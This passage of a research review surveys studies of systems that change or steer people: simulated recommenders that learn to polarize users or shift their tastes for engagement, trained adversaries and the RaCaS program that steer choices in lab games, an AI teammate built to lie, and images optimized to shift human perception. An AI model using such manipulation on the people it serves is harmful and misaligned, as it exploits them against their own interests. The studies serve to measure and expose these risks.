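| Seven provocative days, then ordinary | 0.3 | 2.1 | 17.2 |
| Provocative until she changes or a week is left | 0.3 | 3.0 | 19.3 |

The fixed schedule would beat ordinary items in a thirty-day A/B test, even though the test stores nothing about each user except total clicks. It would lose in a one-week test, so a company can make a blind search capable of finding this strategy just by measuring for longer.

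The arithmetic counts only clicks, so, as with the shop's buttons, it doesn't show whether the change is bad for her. State B could be a habit of getting angry about politics or a new love of chess. Some systems are supposed to change their users. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on defining manipulation, give the example of a system that orders maths exercises for students. People might well ask a recommender to interest them in mathematics too.

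Platforms have a reasonable motive for optimizing for long-term measures. Carroll and colleagues note that one original aim was to reduce clickbait, but they also point out that it allows slower forms of manipulation, which are harder to detect. For example, a recommender might get someone addicted over many posts, though it couldn't with a single one.

### Simulated recommenders that change their users

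In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested whether a standard learning algorithm would learn to influence people's opinions or preferences as a means to more engagement, which they call "user tampering". By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if its recommendations would ever differ from those of a recommender produced by the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' preferences.

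In the simulation, the recommender shows each user thirty political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article from either of the other sources. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. The researchers based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views made some people more polarized.

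The recommender knows only six numbers about a user: how many articles it has shown her from each source and how many of each she has clicked. It used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each possible action in each situation and improves the estimates by trial and error. With left-wing users, it learned a strategy in three phases:

1. For about the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning.
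2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, although she rarely clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles, which she now clicked on more often.

The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users and left the centrist user alone, because the simulation gave it no way to polarize her. It also used the three phases on users whose starting preferences had not appeared in training. Those six numbers do not represent political opinions or the reason an opposing article would provoke someone.

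Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the learned policy with a crude rule that picks sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to whichever has drawn the most clicks per showing. The rule earned similar rewards. This is partly reassuring, because it suggests that a company could have given up the manipulation with little loss of reward. But the researchers consider it a further reason for concern, because the algorithm kept converging on polarization even though a safer policy did about as well. They acknowledge that their simulation is far simpler than any real feed, and they didn't test the deep learning methods that large platforms use.

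In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how far a feed that maximizes engagement moves people from what they originally liked. Their simulated users start with similar tastes, which drift towards whatever tastes the users expect the system to satisfy. Users with certain tastes choose more predictably, which makes them easier to please. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over a longer period. They scored the chosen items by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

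| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning raised engagement by 31%, but the items it recommended had almost no value when judged by users' original tastes. The short-sighted system also changed users' tastes, though less. In the simulation, penalizing shifts away from the two comparison tastes largely solved the problem and reduced engagement to slightly below the short-sighted system's level.

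To apply this penalty to real people, a platform would need to predict how their tastes would develop under each recommender. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to make these predictions from records of what people saw and chose. Like Lang and Forré's proposal for robot training, this relies on an explicit model of people. It also assumes a known rule for how people choose based on their tastes. Such a rule is easy to supply in a simulation but hard to justify for real users.

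These simulations show that a learner can discover how to change people when doing so increases its reward, but not how often that is the case in real life. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which the recommender would act on its incentive to change users.

### How selection can make a short-sighted system look ahead

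*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows why a company may not avoid the problem by rewarding its recommender only for the next click. "Auto-induced distributional shift" means that an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. A news recommender can cause this shift by changing what its readers like or who its readers are.

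A change in who uses an app can look like a change in its readers' tastes. Suppose an app has 100 readers, half of whom click 0.2 times a day and half 0.8 times, so the average is 0.5. If angry headlines drive away 30 of the less active readers, the average rises to 0.63 even though nobody's tastes have changed.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between whether an incentive exists and whether a learning algorithm can discover it. An algorithm that never sees the later effects of its actions may ignore an incentive to change people. They call such an incentive hidden, and warn that a seemingly harmless change to the training method can reveal it to the algorithm.

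The simplest demonstration is a game in which a program can "invest" at each step. Investing subtracts half a point now and adds one point at the next step. A program that always invests averages half a point more per step than one that never does. But a program trained only on its immediate reward should never invest, and in the experiments such programs almost never did.

The researchers then trained many copies at once using population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% of the copies with duplicates of the best 20%. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward. But copies that happened to invest also collected the returns on earlier investments, so they tended to score well and be duplicated. In large populations, the programs often ended up investing, although nobody had changed the reward.

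In the toy case, showing the provocative item is an investment of this kind. A short-sighted recommender doesn't plan such investments, but versions of it will differ by chance in how much they provoke people. If the company keeps whichever version has the most active users after a month, it can still select for provocation. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary retraining and tuning of short-sighted systems might similarly favor whatever manipulation most increases profits.

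Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news service, where seeing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate and changed readers' interests faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, it also changed those interests more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Readers in the simulation would have changed under any recommender, so the result concerns how much population-based training added to that change.

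They also tried to fix the problem by regularly moving each copy to a different environment, so that another copy would benefit from its investments. This worked well in the simple game but not in the news service. Even without population-based training, one short-sighted algorithm sometimes learned to invest, because it did not separate the effect of its current choice from that of its previous one.

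### What Twitter's algorithm showed people

Real feeds are harder to study because people choose whom to follow and may want what the feed shows them. Milli and colleagues tried to separate the algorithm's effect from these choices. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

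The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary from tweet to tweet. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the typical tweet from the algorithm would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological tweets. The algorithm's tweets were also more hostile towards the other political side by 0.24 standard deviations, and readers felt worse about that side by 0.17.

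Readers felt slightly happier after reading the algorithm's tweets, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected the tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, because they thought a platform that tests for retention would learn to please people.

Survey participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18. In internal tests at Twitter, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the platform. For political tweets at least, the algorithm therefore seems to have promoted tweets people react to over tweets they say they want.

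This is fairly good evidence that ranking can exploit existing impulses, though the effects on what people wanted are small. People may also be reluctant to admit that they enjoy an insult. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than US Twitter users overall, and rating twenty tweets in a survey is different from scrolling past them.

Following people's stated wishes would not solve everything either. Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the tweets they said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but most of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Dislike of political opponents may therefore be partly a considered preference, not just an impulse that the algorithm exploits. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose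 from, so a platform with a larger supply might do better.

### Evidence of lasting change

The Twitter audit measured reactions to individual tweets, so it can't show whether the algorithm had lasting effects on people. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election come closer to testing this. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues measured how the platforms' ranking algorithms affected people's feelings about the two political sides. According to Milli and colleagues, Guess's team found no significant effect between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. A companion study found that reshared posts amplified political news without detectably changing beliefs or opinions.

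These results are evidence against the idea that a ranked feed quickly makes the average user more hostile, but they are weaker evidence about slower changes. In the toy case, a user who has reached state B stays there when the provocative items stop, so an experiment that turned off the algorithm after years of use would find no change in her attitudes, even if the algorithm had caused them. Milli and colleagues point out that a feed can also change what everyone writes, which would affect both groups in an experiment. Someone can also form a habit of checking an app without changing her politics.

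Research on YouTube is another reason for caution. Many people suspected that its recommendations led viewers step by step to extreme political videos. Later studies, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so they may have been looking for those videos already.

The Twitter audit and the 2020 experiments did not test for the pattern seen in the simulations, in which a recommender shows someone items she dislikes because they will make her more responsive later. To test for it, researchers could randomly assign people to recommenders trained to maximize engagement over one day or thirty days, then give everyone the same feed and compare their behavior. If the thirty-day group clicked more on that common feed, its recommender would have changed them and not merely chosen better items. Researchers would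 still need to check whether that group approved of the change.

Only the platforms can easily run such a test, and they have little reason to publish a bad result. Carroll and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that Twitter had released parts of its algorithm but not its models' weights, the learned numbers that matter most for this kind of audit.

### Addictive design and the law

Much of the legal dispute over feeds concerns a simpler claim, that they keep people, especially children, using an app more than is good for them. Addictive design has been the subject of trials in the United States and of European Union proceedings against TikTok and Meta, and the companies dispute the accusations. Plaintiffs and regulators can make this claim without showing that a recommender changed anyone's opinions. They can also base it partly on the endless feed itself, which offers the same variable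 reward as a slot machine however the company ranks the posts.

Personalization makes these cases harder to prove than the case against Amazon, because no two users see the same feed. The legal scholar Willis, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, argues that a reasonable-person test fits personalized advertising badly, because a system aims its message at one individual at one moment of the day. She also doubts that companies can monitor all the versions their systems produce. Courts treat intent as important evidence even where the law doesn't require it, but a company whose recommender learned a harmful strategy by trial and error may have no document in which anyone proposed it.

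## Laboratory games in which people's choices were steered

Researchers outside a platform can rarely experiment on its recommender, but they can build a small game in which they control every reward and record every choice. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs to steer people in three such games and then tested the programs on new players. An international competition later used one of these games to compare ways of steering people, so it comes closest to directly measuring how much a model of people helps.

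### Practising on a substitute for people

As in the robot training, people were too slow to respond to every attempt, so Dezfouli and colleagues used a surrogate:

1. People played the ordinary game, with nobody trying to influence them. A neural network learned to predict each choice from the player's earlier choices and what followed them.
2. The researchers froze this network and trained a second program, the adversary, against it. Reinforcement learning made the adversary favour whatever led the network towards a target behaviour.
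3. New people played against the trained adversary.

In two of the games, the network kept running while the new people played. It took in each choice a player made, and the adversary used the network's internal state as a summary of that player's history.

Dezfouli and colleagues used tiny networks with three to ten "cells", units that carry information from one choice to the next. No cell had a label such as "trust" or "impatience".

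### Hiding half of the rewards

In the two-option game, a player chooses between a left and a right square 100 times. After each choice, she sees either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. She never learns what the other square would have paid. Before each choice, the adversary sets which squares will pay, and it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. Its goal is to make her choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

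The network learned from 484 people. Another 157 played against the adversary and chose the target 70% of the time. The researchers compared this with the 50% one might expect if both squares have the same number of rewards, rather than with a control group. A natural preference for one side could explain a little of the difference, but probably not all 20 percentage points.

In simulated games, the adversary often began by assigning rewards to the target square several times in a row. Once the player was choosing that square consistently, the adversary used up the other square's rewards at moments when she was unlikely to choose it. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, which was enough to keep her choosing it and saved rewards for later. If she switched to the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

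Suppose a player chooses the target 70 times and finds 19 rewards, and chooses the other square 30 times and finds 6. She was rewarded 27% of the time on the target and 20% of the time on the other square, although each had 25 rewards in 100 trials. Her preference for the target is a sensible response to misleading evidence, so the adversary's strategy fits the definition of an exploit.

### Provoking mistakes and building trust

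The second game tests whether people can stop themselves from acting. A player sees 350 shapes, one at a time, and has to press the space bar for the common shape (90% of trials) but not for the rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes, and it received no information about the player's responses.

The 139 people who saw the adversary's sequences made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people in the training data had made more errors. It couldn't put them all there, because players would then have needed to stay alert only briefly. The effect is modest, and the researchers appear to have collected the random-order data earlier instead of randomly assigning people to the two conditions.

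The third game has ten rounds. In each one, a player called the investor receives 20 units of money and sends some of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples what she sends, and the trustee can return any part of that amount. If she sends 10, for example, the trustee gets 30 and has to return 10 for both to end the round with 20.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained adversaries to play the trustee against a network that had learned from 232 people. Those people had played with a trustee who repaid random amounts, and they generally invested more after a generous repayment. The researchers trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Another adversary, tested on 155 people, had to make the two players' total earnings equal.

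Each did better at its own goal than the random trustee. This is weaker evidence of steering than it seems, because a trustee that keeps more of the money can earn more even if it doesn't influence what people invest. A comparison with a trustee that always returned the same low share would have been more informative.

### The choice engineering competition

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to test whether quantitative models of choice can steer people better than qualitative psychological principles. The competition used the two-option game, again with 100 choices and 25 one-cent rewards for each option. Entrants could submit a fixed schedule of rewards (the "static" track) or a program that adapted to each player's choices (the "dynamic" track).

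About 6 × 10⁴⁶ fixed schedules satisfy these rules, so an entrant needs some way of narrowing them down. Dan and Loewenstein illustrated the value of a good model with a simulated player who learned the value of each option by Q-learning:

| Schedule | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Target's rewards first, the other option's last | 55% | – |
| Optimized for the correct model | 64% | 70% |
| Optimized for a different model | 53% | 52% |

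The figures are the share of choices that went to the target. A schedule built on the wrong model did slightly worse than the simple rule of thumb.

The organizers then tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited online, each of whom faced only one entry. They used a bandit method to assign players to entries, so the competition as a whole was a blind search, although people had designed every entry.

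Dan, Ori Plonsky and Yonatan Loewenstein published the results in 2025. *Beyond intuition* (2025), Hebrew University's announcement, reports that the most effective schedule was based on CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration), a model designed by Plonsky and Ido Erev that combines the behavioural tendencies in its name. According to the university, this schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

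Yet the highest-scoring entry in the competition was based on a qualitative assumption, that people like patterns and dislike losing them. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the program, called RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick). At first, the program rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth. If the player tries the other option, the pattern stops until she commits to the target again. The program schedules most of the other option's rewards for when she is likely to choose the target, or leaves them until the end of the game.

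The 262 people who played against RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time. Its two versions scored 70.4% and 69.2%, each about five points above the best fixed schedule (95% confidence intervals of 3 to 8 and 2 to 7 points). The university's claim about CATIE therefore probably refers only to the static track.

Even there, the advantage of a quantitative model looks small. Judging by the margins over RaCaS, the best fixed schedule scored about 65%. *Behind RaCaS*, the team's own account, reports that the team's best fixed schedule scored roughly 64%, not significantly different from the winner. That schedule relied on intuitive ideas, such as the power of first impressions. If CATIE produced the winning schedule, it beat this one by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. It may still have beaten the typical intuitive entry by much more.

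### How much a model of people added

The results of Dezfouli and colleagues belong in the same comparison, since their first game had the same rules and the same pay:

| Method | Psychological idea behind it | Adapts to the player | Choices of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues | None stated | Yes | 70% |
| RaCaS | People like patterns | Yes | 69.8% |
| Best fixed schedule in the competition | Probably CATIE | No | About 65% |
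| RaCaS team's fixed schedule | First impressions matter, among others | No | About 64% |

The adversary's result comes from a separate experiment with different players, so small differences mean little. But it did about as well as the best entry in the competition without being given information about what attracts people. It learned tactics similar to those of RaCaS, rewarding the target early and then less often, and hiding the other option's rewards while the player was committed to the target. Adapting to each player may have mattered more than whether a method was based on theory or data, since both adaptive methods beat the fixed schedules by about five points.

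None of this work measures how well pure trial and error would do. Dan and Loewenstein asked entrants whether they had used a quantitative model or qualitative principles, and both involve knowledge of people. Neither the university nor the RaCaS team describes an entry found by trying random schedules on live players. To measure what a model adds, an experiment would have to give two teams the same number of human responses, then let one team fit a model to them while the other only kept whatever scored best.

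The adversary falls between blind search and explicit modelling. It found its strategy by trial and error, but it practised on a response predictor fitted to data from hundreds of people. CATIE and Q-learning are explicit models of people, because their creators wrote down how people are supposed to learn and choose. RaCaS is harder to classify. It has rules for when to give rewards but doesn't predict what the player will do, so most of the psychology behind it was known to its designers but not written into the program.

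The designers got part of that psychology from watching people. Colleagues testing the fixed schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic, which gave the team the idea of rewarding people with a pattern. The team then adjusted the program over several rounds of informal tests. This is the closest thing to trial and error in the accounts of the competition, but people interpreted the results at every step.

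A learned predictor helps train an adversary only if it behaves like the people it replaces. The adversary trained for humans got a Q-learning player to choose the target only 55.2% of the time, and an adversary trained for Q-learning got the network fitted to humans to choose it 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained for humans also did better against its own network (76.4%) than against real people (70%), presumably because part of its strategy exploited quirks of the network that people don't share. The same problem arises when researchers use artificial vision systems to find images that mislead people.

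Larger networks have not removed this problem. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a large model of human choices, on a game in which the better of two options changes partway through. When the model played the game by itself, its behaviour did not match people's. In some runs it seemed to switch between the options at random instead of following the rewards. An adversary trained on such a model in place of people could learn to exploit behaviour that no person shows.

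*Learning to Lie* (2025) tested two attackers that acted as an AI teammate and tried to lower a team's score in 15 of 25 rounds. One predicted people's reliance on its answers with a cognitive model based on theory, the other with a model learned from data. The attacker with the cognitive model could plan through the whole game, while limited computing power kept the other from looking more than five rounds ahead. A difference in their success could therefore come from how far ahead they planned rather than from how they predicted people's reliance.

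### From one-cent rewards to ordinary choices

The players had little reason to resist, because the pattern cost them only a few cents. Those who faced RaCaS found about 25 rewards on average, no more than if they had chosen at random, while players who faced the other entries averaged more than 28. People may compare their options more carefully when a mistake costs a month's rent, although slot machine players lose far more than a few cents in an hour.

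Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of research on nudges, small changes to how people encounter a choice. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the analysis found an average effect of only 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the RaCaS figure measures the distance from an even split, not from a control group. Still, the gap is a good reason not to expect a 70% preference outside the laboratory. The RaCaS team argues that many of the program's settings were arbitrary, so better tuning might have produced an even stronger preference.

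The results probably carry over better to situations that resemble the game. Someone who chooses a pension only once gets no series of rewards that a program could rearrange. A person who scrolls through a feed or plays a slot machine makes hundreds of quick choices and sees each result immediately, and the operator controls what she sees. Companies also don't have to give the alternative an equal number of rewards. However, their users can turn to friends, rival products or sleep instead, while players in these experiments had only two squares to choose from.

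The steering also depended on hiding the reward for the square the player didn't choose. Dan and Loewenstein suggest extending the competition to games that show players the results of both options. If RaCaS lost most of its influence there, that would suggest the hidden rewards were the main cause. If people still preferred the target, the pattern itself would be the better explanation, and showing them more information would protect them less.

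## Images altered to change what people see

Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary against a network that had learned from hundreds of people playing the same game. Experiments with altered photographs show that a search can find ways to influence people without any record of how they respond. Researchers searched for small changes to photographs that made image-recognition networks give wrong answers. When they showed the altered photographs to people, the changes shifted their judgements in the same direction as the networks' errors.

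### How a program finds the changes

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns a probability for each category, such as "cat" or "truck". A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a classifier give a wrong answer.

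To find the changes, a program uses the classifier's gradient, which shows for each value whether raising it a little would make a chosen answer more or less probable. Suppose the picture shows a vase and the chosen answer is "cat":

1. The program calculates the gradient for "cat".
2. It moves every value a small step in the direction that makes "cat" more probable.
3. If a value is now more than ε levels from where it started, the program moves it back to the limit. With ε = 2, a value of 120 has to stay between 118 and 122.
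4. It repeats these steps with the altered picture.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. If a classifier's score for "cat" moves by 0.0001 for each level of change in any value, then moving all 150,528 values two levels in the direction that favors "cat" raises the score by about 30. Moving them two levels in random directions typically changes the score by less than 0.1, because most of the effects cancel out. Real networks are more complicated, but this is roughly why they can withstand random noise and still fail on a carefully chosen pattern of the same size.

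The program can compute the gradient because it has full access to the inside of the network it is attacking. It has no such access to human viewers, and testing every small step on them would be far too slow, so it uses the networks as a surrogate for people.

A pattern that fools one network may depend on a quirk of that network, so researchers often search on several networks at once, called an ensemble, and average their scores. Suppose one change raises the "cat" score by 6 in one of six networks and does nothing in the others, for an average gain of 1. Another raises the score by 2 in all six, for an average gain of 2. The search selects the second change, which is more likely to affect a seventh network too. If human vision relies on some of the same features as the networks, the change may also affect people.

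### Brief glimpses and unlimited viewing

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this on 38 people with images optimized on ten networks. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that cut short further processing. People then chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

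In one condition, neither answer was right. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. In all three groups, they chose the target category more than half the time. In another condition, the right answer was available, and people made more mistakes on altered pictures than on the originals.

Any pattern laid over a picture might cause mistakes, so the researchers also tested the same patterns turned upside down. This kept the amount of change the same, but the patterns no longer lined up with the pictures. The flipped patterns changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. People also made fewer mistakes with the flipped patterns than with the original ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment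 and gives the difference in error rates as 4 to 9 percentage points.

Veerabadran and colleagues concede that the changes were quite large, at up to 32 levels per value, and may have hidden details that people needed, such as the shape of an ear. When people could look at the cat and dog pictures for as long as they liked, they still made errors 13.5% of the time with the aligned patterns, compared with 8.9% with the flipped ones.

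Their main experiments avoided the problem by using smaller changes, from 2 to 16 levels, and never asking people to name the object. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The photograph might show an omelette, so the object itself gave no reason to choose either version. Each of the three experiments had almost 400 participants.

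In one experiment, the program altered one version towards "cat", and the other version had the same changes mirrored from left to right. Averaged over all sizes of change, people chose the unmirrored version 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. It also looked slightly more distorted, but a further test indicated that this wasn't why people chose it. In another experiment, the program altered one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People's choices from the same pair depended on whether the question mentioned "cat" or "truck", so they can't simply have been picking the more distorted picture.

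The effect was reliable even at 2 levels, but small. In the cat-and-truck design, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network not used in the search made it 85.3% of the time. Participants still saw the original object clearly, and *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that they typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

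### Networks trained to resist attack

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found much stronger effects by changing the surrogate. They used adversarially trained networks. In adversarial training, a program keeps generating adversarial images and the network learns to classify them correctly. Such a network presumably can't rely as much on faint patterns that a small change could erase. To fool it, a program has to alter features that matter more, and these may be closer to the ones people use.

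Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine categories of animal, such as dog, frog and insect. When the program only tried to push pictures out of their original category, about 90% of people's answers changed. When it aimed for a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Pictures made by running the same search on ordinary networks, with the same limit, had almost no effect on people. The stronger pictures had about the same effect whether people saw them for 100 or 800 milliseconds.

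These figures aren't directly comparable with the 52%, partly because the size limits work differently. Elsayed, Veerabadran and their colleagues limited how far each value could move, while Gaziv and colleagues limited the total change. To calculate that total, they scaled all values to between 0 and 1, squared each change, added up the squares and took the square root. Their limit was 30, while two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130.

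If the program spreads a total of 30 evenly, every value moves by about 20 of the 255 levels. But it can also leave nine tenths of the picture alone and move the remaining values by about 62 levels, enough to paint a visible feature in one place. If each value can move by at most 2 levels, the total for a picture of the same size can't exceed about 3.

| Study | Size limit | Largest total change, for a picture of the same size | What people had to do | Result |
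|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 32 levels per value | 49 | Name a briefly shown object, with two options | 4–9 points more errors than with flipped patterns |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | 2 levels per value | 3 | Say which of two versions looks more like a cat | 52% made the predicted choice (chance 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Total change of 30 | 30 | Name a briefly shown object, with nine options | 60% chose the target (chance 11%) |

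The best evidence that the choice of surrogate matters is therefore Gaziv and colleagues' own comparison, which kept the limit and the task the same.

### Whether the program simply draws a new object

If a program turns a dog into a passable picture of a cat, people who answer "cat" are not making a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, but assume that their changes did not alter the true category, because people with unlimited time generally still gave the original answer.

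Gaziv and colleagues tested a simple version of this explanation by blending each picture with a random photograph from the target category, keeping the total amount of change the same. Blending barely affected people's answers, so a change of this size doesn't make people see a dog as a cat unless the program chooses it well.

But the program could still be drawing a cat, only much more efficiently than by blending. When it started from random noise, which contained no object to disguise, people reported the target even more often, about 70% of the time, which looks more like drawing than deception. Drawing is a much less plausible explanation for changes of 2 levels, where people still see an omelette and just find one version slightly more like a cat. So the strongest effects come from changes that may alter what the picture shows, and the changes that clearly don't alter it have only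 weak effects.

### How far people and networks agree

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) argues that people and networks agree much less on adversarial images than some researchers had claimed. It mainly disputes *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), a study in which people saw strange patterns that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects. Participants chose from 48 labels, and about 90% of them agreed with the network more often than chance. But the average participant agreed on only about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% by chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of participants would have agreed more often than chance even if they had been blindfolded.

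Agreement also depended on which answers people could choose from. One pattern, which the network labelled a volcano, contained a glowing orange curve. People can guess "volcano" if the other options are unrelated, but less easily if they are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Across ten such pictures, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the alternatives shared the pictures' obvious features. Chance was 25%. For pictures that fooled an ensemble of ten networks, agreement fell slightly below chance.

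This criticism applies mainly to patterns that don't look like anything. Dujmović and colleagues accept that the photographs altered by Elsayed's team had an effect, but stress that it was small. The objection about answer options applies less to the later experiments of Veerabadran and colleagues, because people compared two versions of one photograph instead of choosing among labels. People may still have relied on superficial features, such as a trace of fur-like texture. That would be a good reason to doubt that networks see as people do, but the texture would still have influenced people's choices.

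Networks trained to resist attack also differ from people more than the 60% figure might suggest. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two such networks assigned different categories with high confidence, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two categories.

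Each answer had to match one network and contradict the other, so the average agreement with people for any pair of networks had to be 50%. In the researchers' simulations, a network that closely matched human vision would still have matched people's answers about 86% of the time. The four networks used to make the pictures did so only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The participants weren't guessing, because the majority answer of the others predicted an individual's choice about 86% of the time. Another 17 networks, which weren't used to make the pictures, matched people's answers 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

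Reznik and colleagues point out that images altered to affect a network can also affect people, even when the two correspond only partly. An attacker needs some changes that work on both, but others can work only on the network. Transfer was also partial in the two-option game, where the adversary steered its practice network more successfully than it steered people.

### What the networks had learned from people

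None of these searches used data from the people who later saw the pictures, and none relied on a theory of how people recognize objects. The closest thing to such a theory was a layer that Elsayed and colleagues added to their networks to imitate the blurring of the human eye. Veerabadran and colleagues used it too, but couldn't detect a reliably strong benefit.

The networks did depend on people in another way, because they had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people had taken and sorted into categories. A network trained on those labels learns which visual patterns go with the things people call cats. Its gradient for "cat" therefore depends on a huge number of human judgements, though nobody made those judgements to help a program influence viewers. If the labels had been random, the gradient probably would not have pointed towards anything a person would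 find cat-like.

How closely a network resembles the brain seems to matter less. The design of convolutional networks is based partly on the primate visual system, while self-attention networks use a design that engineers first developed for language. Veerabadran and colleagues found that images altered using either kind of network influenced people. When people compared the two directly, they more often chose the image from the self-attention networks, where the changes tended to follow the edges of objects. The researchers conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

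### Sohl-Dickstein's argument about stronger manipulation

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the papers by Elsayed's and Veerabadran's teams, thinks these results are a reason to worry more about "manipulative superstimuli" aimed at us. In a short talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) notes that optimized images can make an artificial network give almost any answer, and that the same images affect people to some degree. He also describes his habit of scrolling through Twitter for two hours at a time, even though its algorithm only rearranges existing posts. A system that generated video, sound and text for one particular person could vary far more, and he doubts that he could resist it.

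The argument gives a reason to look for such stimuli, but it doesn't show that they exist. The near-total control applies to networks whose gradients a program can calculate, and no one has a gradient for a human brain. The smallest changes to the images shifted people's choices by about two percentage points. That could still matter across a population. If a million people were evenly split between two options, it would change about 20,000 choices. But people aren't evenly split on most questions, and participants in the experiments were choosing between two nearly identical pictures.

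The experiments also measured what a picture looked like to people, not what they believed, felt or wanted afterwards. Veerabadran and colleagues ask whether an altered photograph could make a politician seem more trustworthy, but leave the question open. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) covers facial expressions, but how people read an expression differs from how a picture makes them feel. None of the three studies tailored images to individuals, and such tailoring is central to Sohl-Dickstein's fear.

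The work of Gaziv and colleagues best supports his argument, because a better surrogate revealed strong effects that ordinary networks had not. There is less evidence that surrogates will keep improving in this way. Their network trained against the largest attacks influenced people less efficiently than the one trained against medium-sized attacks. Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between how well their 17 networks resisted attack and how well they agreed with people.

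### Photographs optimized to win a choice

In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) studied choices closer to everyday decisions. They optimized pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates to win comparisons judged by an AI model that can interpret images. In each of up to 30 rounds, the judge compared versions of a picture and explained its choice, a language model used the explanation to propose new edits, and an image editor made them. The edits were visible and had to keep the product, building or person the same.

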